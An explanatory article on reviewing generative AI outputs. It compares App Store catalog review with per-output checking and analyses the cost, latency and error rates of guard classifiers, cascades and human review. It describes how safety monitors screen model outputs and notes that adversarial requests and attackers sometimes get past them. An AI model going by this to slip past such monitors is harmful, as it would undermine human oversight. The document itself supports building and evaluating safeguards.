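# Reviewing generated content: from checking a catalog once to checking every output

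## How a catalog is reviewed, and what changes when items are made on request

Content review means checking material against a policy and holding back, removing or correcting whatever breaks it. App stores, film libraries and stock-image agencies mostly practise catalog review, in which people or programs check each finished item once, before publication, and everyone who requests it then receives that same item. Generative AI systems instead compose text, images or computer code in response to a request. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT writes a new reply to every message, so nobody can approve its replies before the company releases the system. Reviewers can check what users actually receive only after the system has made it, which is called per-output review. An output is one item that a generative system returns for one request, such as a reply, an image or a piece of code, and a violation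 is an output that breaks the policy in force.

One full example of catalog review shows which conveniences disappear once a machine makes the items on request.

### Catalog review at Apple's App Store

Apple's *App Review* page lists what developers must submit for review before it can appear in the store: apps, updates, bundles of apps, in-app purchases and in-app events. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* cover safety, performance, business, design and legal matters. They require a submission to be the final version, with working links, no placeholder text, the app's servers switched on and a demo account if users need to log in. Developers must also describe every new feature in notes to the reviewer and may not hide any, so the reviewer should see the same product that customers will get.

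Apple checks App Store submissions first with software and then with human reviewers. MacRumors' *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store* (2021) summarizes trial documents from Epic Games' antitrust suit against Apple that describe a tool named Mercury. It analyses an app statically, by examining the code without running it, and dynamically, by running the app and recording such things as battery use, file access and requests for private data. According to the court's *Epic v. Apple order* (2021), the human reviewer then confirms that the app matches its marketing description and considers whether the permissions it requests make sense for its task, so a tic-tac-toe game that requests camera access may be rejected. At the time, about 500 reviewers handled some 100,000 submissions a week, or 200 per reviewer, which allows an average of twelve minutes each in a forty-hour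 week. Apple has since relied more on machine learning. Its *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) describes systems that detect malicious patterns, measure how similar apps are and flag suspicious changes in updates, leaving reviewers more time for the doubtful cases.

Apple approves a specific version of an app, so when the developer changes the app, the new version goes through review again. In 2025, Apple rejected more than 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates. If a reviewer finds another problem in an update that fixes bugs, Apple may release the update and leave the problem for the next submission, unless it involves legal or safety issues.

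According to Apple's developer page, 90% of app reviews take less than 24 hours. *Mac App Store Review Times Increasing* (Tsai, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Apple gave figures of under 48 hours for 90% of reviews and a day and a half on average, while developers reported waiting five days or more for Mac software. Developers can tolerate these delays, but someone who asks a chatbot a question won't wait hours or days for an answer.

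Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* counts 9,100,620 submissions reviewed in the year and 2,093,244 rejected, or 23%. Apple's *The App Store prevented more than $9 billion in fraudulent transactions* (2025) puts the number reviewed in 2024 at a little over 7.7 million. In the 2025 rejections, reviewers cited the performance rules, which cover crashes, unfinished apps and inaccurate descriptions, far more often than the safety rules (1,354,418 cases compared with 151,159). Apple approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them.

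Some bad apps still get through review. In November 2026, Holt described a program that could access a phone's microphone, photos, videos and WhatsApp chats (*A spyware app was reportedly on the App Store for six months*, 2026). It posed as a tool for people with network problems, and Apple removed it only after outside researchers raised the alarm (Tsai, *UltraMob Government Malware in the App Store*, 2026). Other apps are acceptable when reviewed but change afterward, so users no longer receive what the reviewer approved. Apple removed nearly 59,000 of these in 2025, including puzzle games and calculators that had been turned into tools for fraud, and tightened its rule against the practice in October 2026, according to a report by the Japanese technology site すまほん!! (*審査後に「変身」する悪質アプリ、ついにアップルが強硬策*, 2026). Most of a generative app's content is also created after the review, though this happens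 openly.

### One check, many uses

The economics of catalog review rest on a simple division. If a check costs *c*, and people use the checked item *N* times, then checking costs

*c* / *N* per use.

We can estimate *N* from Apple's figures. In 2025, users downloaded apps about 930 million times in an average week, not counting repeat downloads, or about 48 billion times in the year. Dividing by the 9.1 million submissions reviewed gives about 5,300 downloads per review. Rejected submissions belong in the divisor because Apple pays to review them too. If a review costs, say, $10, that is about a fifth of a cent per download.

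A much larger *N* is defensible. Counting repeat downloads brings it to about 17,000. Counting updates brings it to about 287,000, because phones automatically install more than 46 billion of them each week, and each one is a copy of something Apple reviewed. These figures are averages, and most apps get few downloads, as Tsai points out. For an app with fifty downloads, the same $10 review costs 20 cents per download. Apple can afford that because popular apps lower the average cost per download.

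A generated output is used once, so *N* = 1 and the $10 review costs $10 per use. To get back to a fifth of a cent per use, the check must cost a fifth of a cent. No human reviewer works at that price, so either a program must do most of the checking or most outputs must go unchecked.

Setting *N* to 1 is a simplification, because a user may post a generated picture that thousands of people see, and a programmer may ship a generated function to every customer. But the provider does not know at the moment of generation which outputs will reach other people. When a developer generates material in advance and does not change it afterward, *N* is large again and catalog review works as before. Steam, Valve's store for computer games, accordingly distinguishes content generated before release from content generated live during play.

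Volume is a second difficulty, after price. Apple receives 9.1 million submissions a year, or about 25,000 a day. ChatGPT's users sent more than 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which summarizes a study by researchers at Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. Each message normally gets one reply, so ChatGPT produced roughly 100,000 outputs for every App Store submission. Reviewing a day's outputs at twelve minutes each would take more than 60 million people working eight-hour days, or about five million at one minute each.

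The message count is old and probably too low now. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time of the count, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of people using it at more than 1 billion. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. Neither publication gives a new daily total. App Store submissions have also grown, to more than 200,000 a week in early 2026, but the gap between messages and submissions is still of the same order of magnitude.

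### Before, between and after

A provider can check a generative system when the request arrives, after the output is generated but before it reaches the user, or after delivery. Reviewing "afterward" means reviewing after generation, so it covers the last two. Checking the request is useful, but it is not per-output review because there is no output yet to examine.

Checking the request is the cheapest course, since a refused request costs nothing to generate. Its weakness is that it rests on a prediction. Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, gives the example of the image generator Midjourney, which for a time tried to prevent sexualized pictures by refusing any request that contained certain anatomical words. A user who typed "cervix" got no image at all, whatever the purpose. The opposite error happens as well. A perfectly innocent request can lead to a bad output,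 and the same request can produce an acceptable output on one occasion and a violation on the next, so that no reading of the request alone would tell them apart. (Gahntz also counts as moderation the training that makes a model less inclined to produce hateful text, and the decision of a hosting site to block a model altogether. Both can matter more than any filter, but they act on the generator and leave its individual outputs unexamined.)

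The provider can examine the actual item after generating it and withhold it before delivery. This is the closest equivalent to catalog review for generated items. But it adds delay while the user is waiting, so the check can take perhaps a second or two. An App Store reviewer has minutes to examine an app, and the developer will wait days for the result.

After delivery, the provider has time to use slower and better methods and to take account of complaints, but it can no longer prevent the first use. Suppose Apple discovers a bad app after *k* of the *N* downloads it would eventually have had. Removing it spares the remaining *N* − *k* users, which may be nearly all of them. For an output with a single reader, *N* and *k* are both 1, so removal spares nobody. The provider can still usefully warn the user, suspend an account that was seeking violations, or adjust its filters for the next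 request, but it can't undo the delivery.

Generating items on request does have an advantage over a catalog. If a catalog reviewer approves a bad item, every later user gets it, while a bad chatbot reply at first harms only one person. But a fault in the generator can produce similar bad replies for many people, and the provider has to catch each one separately.

### Counting violations and errors

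Whatever decides whether an output is a violation is the judge. It may be a person, a classifier (a program trained to sort items into categories), a language model, or, for code, a test suite. Judges err in two directions. They flag acceptable outputs, and they pass violations. Suppose a judge examines all 10,000 outputs that a small service produces in a month, with these results:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
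| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable outputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all outputs in a stated period that are violations, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The miss rate is the share of violations that the judge passes, 10 in 100, or 10%. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the judge flags, 495 in 9,900, or 5%. These three rates have different denominators. The judge flagged nearly 6% of all outputs, which is not the prevalence or either error rate.

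In practice, a provider can easily fill in only the bottom row of such a table, by counting what its judge flagged and passed. The other rows require somebody to find out which decisions were right. Apple's bottom row for 2025 is 2.1 million submissions rejected and about 7 million not rejected. The *Epic v. Apple order* observes that rejection rates don't measure errors, since Apple may approve or reject an app for good reasons or bad ones. The rate fell from about 25% in 2024 to 23% in 2025, which could be because apps got better or because reviewers became laxer. The order does cite testimony from a former head of app review that the error rate was around 15% in 2015, which it considers relatively small, but a single overall rate does not separate misses from false alarms. A store that wrongly rejects many harmless apps and one that admits many harmful ones could both have a 15% error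 rate.

The removals do not fill the gap either. Apple removed 166,899 apps from the store in 2025, but 72,271 of those went in a cleanup of outdated apps, and the count excludes apps that nobody has caught. Heer (2026), in *Government Malware Was Just Sitting in Apple's App Store for Months*, remarks that outsiders therefore cannot tell how unusual the spyware case was. Heer also guessed that the "over 2 million problematic app submissions" in Apple's publicity were all rejections for any reason, and the total in the transparency report supports this. Tsai compares the situation to asking whether driving is safe and getting press releases about collisions avoided, which is a count of flags, instead of deaths per mile, which is a prevalence.

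Tsai also distinguishes between what a store contains and what a typical user is likely to encounter. If 1% of apps are malicious but hardly anyone downloads them, the prevalence per app is 1% and the prevalence per download is far lower. Anyone quoting a rate for a catalog has to say which one they mean. When each output serves one request, the two rates are the same, which makes generated content slightly simpler to measure.

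### Three things review can deliver

The most obvious benefit of review is that it stops individual bad items. In the table, the judge stops 90 of them, provided it runs before delivery. For the users who would have received those outputs, that is most of what matters about the system. But the number of items stopped, however large, doesn't show how many got past.

Measuring how often bad items occur takes different work from blocking them. A provider that filters nothing could still draw a few hundred outputs at random after delivery, have careful people judge them, and estimate that about 1% are bad. That estimate would be important to know, but producing it would not have protected anyone. A provider with an excellent filter may be protecting people very well, but it may be unable to show this without a similar sample.

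A limit on the rate is the hardest thing to promise, for instance that no more than 2 in 1,000 outputs delivered next month will be violations. In the table, 10 of the 9,415 delivered outputs were violations, about 1 in 1,000, so last month would have met that limit. But next month's outputs do not exist yet. A library with a fixed stock of films can measure the share of bad ones and rely on that figure the following month, because the films will be the same. A generative system will receive new requests, so its provider needs some reason to think they will resemble the old ones, as well as a margin for chance variation.

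## Automatic checks on every output: steps, delay and computing cost

Checking every output with a program makes the user wait longer and requires extra computing from the provider. Some arrangements hide nearly all of the delay without reducing the computing, while others need less computing but make a few users wait longer.

### One request through the checks

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks that Uber runs around its customer-facing assistants. Suppose a customer asks a ride-booking assistant to change a pickup point. Before the assistant receives the message, a language model compares it with a written description of what the assistant is for and what it must refuse. A request for medical advice would fail this check, and the system would generate nothing. If the request passes, the assistant writes a reply, which the same model compares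 with a description of permitted and prohibited answers. The customer sees the reply only if it passes too.

In load tests, each of these checks took a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds (ms), and nine in ten finished within about 60 ms, against a target of 100 ms. With two checks per exchange, a typical customer waits perhaps 40 to 50 ms longer, plus network time. The checks are this fast partly because the verdict is a single token (a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models read and write). The system also saves time by processing the instructions and policy once and storing the result, since they are the same for every check and make up about 93% of what the checking model reads.

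Uber could have used a smaller model, but it would have annoyed customers by rejecting legitimate requests. The smallest candidate, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. The model Uber chose approved 99% to 100%, but it also let through 15% of a set of adversarial requests, more than any other candidate. It has 30 billion parameters but is quick because it uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token.

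When the output classifier flags a reply, the provider can block it, cut it short, send it to a human reviewer or generate another one. Regenerating gives the user an answer, but it also lets more violations through, because each new attempt is another chance for the classifier to miss one. Suppose that half the replies to a certain request would be violations, and that the classifier misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies. If the system generates one reply and blocks it when flagged, 5% of the users who send this request receive a violation, 47.5% receive an acceptable reply and 47.5% receive nothing. If the system instead regenerates until a reply passes, every user receives a reply, but 9.5% (5 / 52.5) receive a violation. A provider that regenerates should therefore limit the number of attempts, and might reasonably stop after the first for the most serious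 policies.

### Checking during generation

Uber's output check waits for the whole reply, but many chatbots display text as the model generates it. A long answer can take many seconds, and the user looks at an empty screen if the provider holds back the text until the end. If the provider displays the text immediately, the user may read a violation before the check has run.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, compare three schedules for the guard, as researchers call a classifier that watches a generator's outputs. Let the reply have *N* tokens in *M* sentences, let the generator produce *v* tokens per second, and let one call to the guard take *D* seconds. Generation alone takes *N* / *v*. The total time is then

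- *N* / *v* + *D*, if the guard checks the finished reply;
- *N* / *v* + *M* × *D*, if the generator pauses for a check after each sentence;
- *N* / *v* + (*M* − 1) × Δ + *D*, if the guard checks each sentence while the generator continues, where Δ = max(0, *D* − *N* / (*M* × *v*)).

In the parallel schedule, new text goes into a hidden buffer, and the user sees only text that has passed the guard's check. While the guard examines the text so far, the generator writes the next sentence. The term *N* / (*M* × *v*) is the time it takes to generate an average sentence. If the guard finishes within that time, Δ is zero; otherwise, each sentence is delayed by the difference. The final check always adds the full *D* because there is no next sentence to generate while it runs.

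The average reply in Yu and colleagues' data had 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and a call to the guard took 36 ms. Checking the finished reply therefore adds 36 ms, and pausing adds 16 × 36 = 576 ms. Parallel checking adds only 36 ms as long as a ten-token sentence takes at least 36 ms to generate, which holds up to about 278 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, a sentence takes 31.25 ms, so Δ is 4.75 ms and the total is 15 × 4.75 + 36, or about 107 ms. (The paper gives 102.5 ms.)

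At ordinary speeds, then, checking at the end and checking in parallel add the same 36 ms to the whole reply. The user's experience is very different, though. These are the times at 40 tokens per second, leaving aside the time needed to process the request:

| Schedule | First sentence appears | Reply complete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 0.25 s | 4.00 s |
| Check the finished reply | 4.04 s | 4.04 s |
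| Pause at each sentence | 0.29 s | 4.58 s |
| Check in parallel | 0.29 s | 4.04 s |

Parallel checking is clearly the best of the three for the user. However, the figures are estimates, which Yu and colleagues calculated from average lengths and an average call time without timing a live service. Real sentences vary in length. A three-token sentence takes 19 ms to generate at 160 tokens per second, so the user would wait briefly for the guard. SentGuard also splits text at commas as well as full stops, so its "sentences" are shorter than ordinary ones.

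Parallel checking hides the delay without reducing the work. If a 160-token reply is checked every 10 tokens, the guard runs 16 times instead of once, and each time it judges everything generated so far. Unless it stores its earlier calculations, it reads 10 + 20 + … + 160 = 1,360 tokens of reply instead of 160. Stopping bad replies early offsets some of this work. On five test sets, SentGuard flagged violations after 5% to 27% of the text on average, which saved 64 to 451 tokens per violation. But if 1% of replies are violations, saving 451 tokens on each averages fewer than five tokens per reply over all traffic.

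Frequent checks also give the guard more chances to raise a false alarm, since one mistaken flag stops the reply. If a guard wrongly flagged 0.5% of partial replies, independently each time, sixteen checks would stop 7.7% of acceptable replies. Successive checks are not independent, so this estimate is too high, but the effect is not negligible. SentGuard wrongly stopped 7.41% of acceptable replies, averaged over the five test sets, and caught 90.5% of violations within the first two sentences. Such test sets contain many borderline cases, so the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic is probably lower.

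### Checking every token

A guard can also check each token separately. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small detector to the generator. To produce each token, a language model computes many layers of intermediate numbers, known as its internal states. The detector uses some of these instead of processing the text again. The system holds back each token until the detector has scored it.

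Wei and colleagues timed this on a generator with 8 billion parameters. With the detector running, a reply of 1,024 tokens took 21.71 seconds instead of 19.32, an increase of 12.36%, or 2.33 ms per token. The first token appeared after 127 ms instead of 104. They ran one request at a time and did not overlap the detector's work with the generator's, so a parallel design might reduce the delay.

HaloGuard 2.0 is a separate model with 0.8 billion parameters that scores the text token by token. On one H100, an Nvidia data-center chip, it takes 23.7 ms to score one token in each of 64 replies at once. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, report this as 0.37 ms per token per reply, which is each reply's share of the 23.7 ms. That makes the guard look about six times faster than ADTGuard, but every token still takes 23.7 ms to check. The guard checks each token while the generator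 produces the next one, so it adds no continuing delay if the generator produces no more than about 42 tokens per second.

ADTGuard's test generator took 18.8 ms per token without a guard. If HaloGuard checked that generator's tokens at the same 23.7 ms, it would fall 4.9 ms further behind with each one. Over 1,024 tokens, this would add about five seconds if the system waited for every verdict, roughly twice the delay that ADTGuard caused. Anyone comparing guards needs the share of computing to estimate how many machines the provider must buy, and the time per step to estimate how long users will wait.

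Whether a guard holds up generation depends as much on the generator's speed as on the guard's. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) measured guards that took 2.4 to 9.5 ms per decision. That is 24% to 97% of the time a generator with 8 billion parameters takes per token, but only 2% to 10% for one with 70 billion.

Users can still see part of a violation even when the system checks every token before release, because the first words of a bad reply are often harmless in themselves and the evidence builds up gradually. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, a request for euphemistic ridicule of somebody's weight, the detector flagged the reply at token 105, after the system had released four of the taunts.

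Kavumba and colleagues try to address this problem by training a guard to forecast harm. They took partial replies, had four language models continue each one four times, and had another model score the sixteen results for harm. The guard learned to predict the average score from the partial reply alone. Of 813 violations, it flagged 92.6% by the end of the sentence in which the harm began, flagged 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. For the most severe policies, Lenin and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of holding back a short stretch of text before displaying it. This brings back a little of the delay that token-level checking avoids, but it seems worthwhile where any leak would be serious.

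An output classifier may also base its decisions on the request instead of the reply. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of their guard on 332 pairs of replies, each with one acceptable reply and one violation in answer to the same request. The guard classified both replies correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both in 45.8%, neither in 40.4%, and never the acceptable one alone. A guard that relied on the replies would sometimes have flagged only the acceptable one, so this guard must have relied mostly on the request. It could do well in training without using the reply because nearly all the violations in the training data were harmful from the first token. Such a guard has much the same weakness as a request classifier, but it runs later and uses more computing. Lenin and colleagues then trained on matched pairs, which helped, but the released version still had a miss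 rate of 19.5% and a false alarm rate of 14.3% over six test sets.

### Cascades

A provider can save computing by running a cheap check on every output and a costlier one only on what the first flags. This arrangement is a cascade. If the first check costs *c*₁ per output, the second costs *c*₂, and the first sends on a share *p* of outputs to the second, then the average cost is

*c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂ per output.

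*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per check, the cascade uses an average of 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units. That is 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, and the first classifier accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or about 77%, of the cascade's total.

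With computation divided this way, sending fewer outputs to the second classifier saves little. Even if the first classifier sent on none, the average would fall only from 0.433 to 0.333. Reducing the computation in the first check saves much more. Anthropic replaced that check with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the generator's internal states. The generator already computes those states, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference with Google's Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier the size of the 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion.

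The probe forwards about 5.5% of traffic. With *c*₁ close to zero, the formula gives an average compute of about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.433. This matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The two stages of a cascade need different thresholds. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computing but does not stop the reply, so the first classifier can use a low threshold. Any violation it misses gets through, because the second classifier never receives that output. If the first classifier misses 2% of violations and the second misses 8% of those that reach it, the cascade misses 9.8% of violations (1 − 0.98 × 0.92). Anthropic therefore set its first classifier to flag the vast majority of known bad examples.

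The formula for cost also gives the average delay if we replace prices with times, but delays differ between users. Most wait only for the first check, while those whose outputs it flags wait for both. Many of these users have done nothing wrong, and they may notice that questions on certain subjects get slower answers.

### Anthropic's results for one class of harm

The classifiers in Anthropic's cascade, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers, cover only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about permitted and prohibited content. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first system, published in 2025, increased computing by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%. For the January 2026 system, the figures are about 1% and 0.05%.

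Cunningham and colleagues compare the stages between, taking the computing cost of the previous generation as 100%:

| System | Computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation: separate request and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and reply together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

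The computing cost first rose by half because a larger model now had to check the replies. It then fell by a factor of 5.4. A newer second-stage classifier and more efficient software around it account for a factor of three, and the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8. This is somewhat less than the 2.3 that the rounded figures above imply.

Most of the drop in refusals came before the cascade, from 0.38% of traffic in the first published system to 0.073% in the previous generation. The final version refuses slightly more than the version before it but uses one-eighth as much computing.

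The 0.05% figure comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a classifier runs on real traffic without blocking anything. It counts every request the system would have refused, or one in 2,000. Anthropic describes these requests as harmless, and most of them probably are, but human review is needed to establish how many were false alarms. Determined attackers still sometimes succeed.

A provider has many other policies to enforce, including those on fraud, harassment, self-harm and private data, and it cannot assume that enforcing each will take as little computing. Even at 1% each, ten separate systems would add 10% to computing. A single classifier might cover several policies with less computing, but it would probably have to send on a larger share of traffic, since fraud and harassment come up more often than nerve agents.

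### Models that read the policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives a much higher figure. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing, whereas Anthropic's percentages are additions to the computing that the model itself needs. OpenAI does not define the total, but if it means the computing used to run the product, 16% of the total is the same as adding 19% to the rest. That is close to the figure for Anthropic's first system and far above the figure for its latest.

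The reasoning takes place in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI has also released models that work the same way, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in versions with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. Like Safety Reasoner, they receive the policy along with the output to be judged, and they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. An ordinary classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from thousands of examples that people have labelled as acceptable or not.

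This takes more computation because the model is larger, reads more and, above all, writes more. Language models write one token at a time, so 300 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens per second would take three seconds. Uber's checks also give a model a written policy, but Uber stores the processed policy text and asks for a one-token verdict, and the check takes about 20 ms. It seems, then, that the policy text need not add much computation or delay, and that most of both comes from the reasoning.

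In exchange, the provider can respond to a new kind of misuse by revising the written policy, without collecting thousands of examples and retraining a classifier. Reviewers can also read the model's reasoning to see why it flagged something, which helps them find unclear wording in the policy. According to OpenAI, the method works particularly well where a harm is new or changing, where examples are scarce, and where the distinctions are too fine for a small classifier.

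OpenAI often launches a new model with strict policies and a relatively large amount of computing for Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks in practice. The 16% may therefore reflect heavy use of computing in the early weeks of a launch more than Safety Reasoner's long-term use.

OpenAI has found, however, that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons before giving a verdict. For a stable policy with plenty of examples, a trained classifier may well be more accurate and use less computing power.

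OpenAI also uses a cascade to limit computation. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner judges only that. The computation is split between the stages differently than in Anthropic's approach. Suppose a call to the reasoning model takes 100 times as much computation as a call to the small classifier, and the classifier sends on 2% of outputs. With *c*₁ set to 1, the average per output is 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3, and the reasoning model accounts for two thirds of that. Halving *p*, the share sent on, would reduce the average from 3 to 2, a saving of a third, whereas in Anthropic's first cascade it would save only about 12%.

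A cascade does not shorten the reasoning for the outputs that reach Safety Reasoner. In some circumstances, OpenAI therefore runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so that the user does not have to wait for the result. OpenAI can still intervene if Safety Reasoner flags the reply, but by then the user may have read some or all of it.

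## False alarms and the cost of human review

Programs can check every output, but people still have to decide which flags are right, and a human decision costs far more than an automatic check. When violations are rare, false alarms far outnumber them even if the false alarm rate is very low, so reviewers spend nearly all their time on acceptable outputs.

### An illustration with 2.5 billion outputs a day

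Suppose a chatbot produces 2.5 billion outputs a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is a violation, and a classifier checks them all with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 0.05%. The volume is roughly what OpenAI (2025) reported for ChatGPT in July 2025. The prevalence and error rates are assumptions, although Anthropic's latest classifiers would refuse about 0.05% of traffic for one class of harm. The day's results are as follows, with false alarms rounded:

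| | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violations | 22,500 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Acceptable outputs | 1,250,000 | 2,498,725,000 | 2,499,975,000 |
| Total | 1,272,500 | 2,498,727,500 | 2,500,000,000 |

Only 22,500 of the 1,272,500 flags, or 1.8%, are correct. The flags cover about 1 output in 2,000, but if each reviewer makes 500 decisions a day, checking them all takes about 2,500 reviewers on duty every day, weekends included. Each would find about nine violations a day. Making 500 decisions in an eight-hour shift allows just under a minute for each, which is realistic. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 600 to 800 items a day for social media moderators, and a chatbot's reply can take longer to read than a post.

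With prevalence π, miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *a*, the share of flags that are correct, known as precision, is

π(1 − *m*) / [π(1 − *m*) + (1 − π)*a*].

At $20 an hour, the wage that Tonneau and colleagues assume for English-language moderators, each decision costs 32 cents. The next table keeps the same classifier and changes only the prevalence:

| Prevalence | Flags that are correct | Decisions per violation found | Cost per violation found |
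| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 1.1 | $0.34 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 64% | 1.6 | $0.50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15% | 6.6 | $2.10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.8% | 57 | $18 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.18% | 557 | $178 |

Once false alarms far outnumber violations, each tenfold drop in prevalence makes each violation cost about ten times as much to confirm. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 500 to 9 in a million for half the flags to be correct.

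### The full cost and the choice of threshold

Human time is only one part of what review costs. Let *V* be the number of outputs a day, *c* the price of an automatic check, *r* the price of a human decision, *h* the harm done by a violation that gets through, and *b* the loss to a user whose acceptable output the system blocks. The daily cost is

*V* × [*c* + *r*(π(1 − *m*) + (1 − π)*a*) + *h*π*m* + *b*(1 − π)*a*].

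The terms represent, in order, automatic checks, human time spent on flags, harm from misses, and loss to users from false alarms. A cascade of automatic checks changes *c*. The equation assumes that the system blocks a flagged output at once and that people review it afterward, since few users would wait for a reviewer. A user therefore loses the reply even if the reviewer later finds it acceptable. The reviewer can still lift an unfair account suspension, refer a serious case to the authorities, or correct the examples used to train the classifier.

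A classifier usually gives each output a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which it counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more violations and raises more false alarms. Suppose *c* is a thousandth of a cent, *r* is 32 cents, *h* is $100 and *b* is 10 cents. The values of *h* and *b* are guesses, as are the error rates at the high and low thresholds:

| | High threshold | Middle threshold | Low threshold |
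| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alarm rate | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Miss rate | 30% | 10% | 4% |
| Reviewers needed | 535 | 2,545 | 10,048 |
| Automatic checks | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Human review | $86,000 | $407,000 | $1,608,000 |
| Harm from misses | $750,000 | $250,000 | $100,000 |
| Loss to users | $25,000 | $125,000 | $500,000 |
| Total per day | $886,000 | $807,000 | $2,233,000 |

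The middle threshold costs the least in this example. Moving to the low one would prevent another 1,500 violations a day, but reviewing and blocking would cost about $1.58 million more a day, or $1,050 for each violation prevented. A provider needs different thresholds for different policies, because $1,050 is too much to spend to prevent an insult but very little to spend to prevent usable instructions for a weapon.

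Tonneau and colleagues measured this tradeoff on real posts. Trained native speakers annotated 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, and the researchers estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. No threshold on any classifier they tested gave both high precision and high recall (the share of violations caught). When asked for a yes or no answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had high recall but very low precision.

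The classifiers were much better at ranking. A team that read only the top-scoring 3.2% of tweets would find about half the hateful ones, at roughly one for every 22 tweets it read. Tonneau and colleagues simulated this kind of triage, ranking tweets by both score and early engagement, such as likes and replies. With three reviewers per tweet, preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets across eight languages would take about 21,700 moderator positions and cost 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue. Finding 80% of the hateful tweets would cost 16.6%. Preventing engagement costs less because 11% of the hateful tweets drew 80% of the engagement. A chatbot provider cannot save money this way because most replies have a single reader, but it can still review the most serious suspected violations first.

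Bluesky, a social network, seems to operate nearer the high threshold. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found 27 violations in a random set of posts. Bluesky had labelled only six posts in the set, all correctly. It had caught six of the ten violations of kinds that it labels automatically, and none of the other 17, which depended on moderators who usually see only what users report or software surfaces. Six labels are too few to establish a precision of 100%. In a larger set of posts that Bluesky had moderated, 83.7% broke the rules, according to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026). Both figures are far above the illustration's 1.8%, partly because violations were much more common on Bluesky, at 2.7% of random posts.

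### How people compare with models

In the equation, a human decision counts as correct, but reviewers make mistakes too. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six models that can process images as well as text, three of which also took video directly. The task was brand safety, which means finding videos that advertisers would not want next to their ads. The team, from the brand-safety company Zefr, used 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, 500 in each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Of these videos, 823 were risky. Reviewers and models judged at most the first 60 seconds of each video.

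| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost for 1,500 videos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

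F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Human review cost about 65 cents per video, 35 times as much as Flash-Lite at about 2 cents. The two most expensive models were among the least accurate. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught slightly more of the risky videos than people did, so people's advantage was mainly that they raised fewer false alarms.

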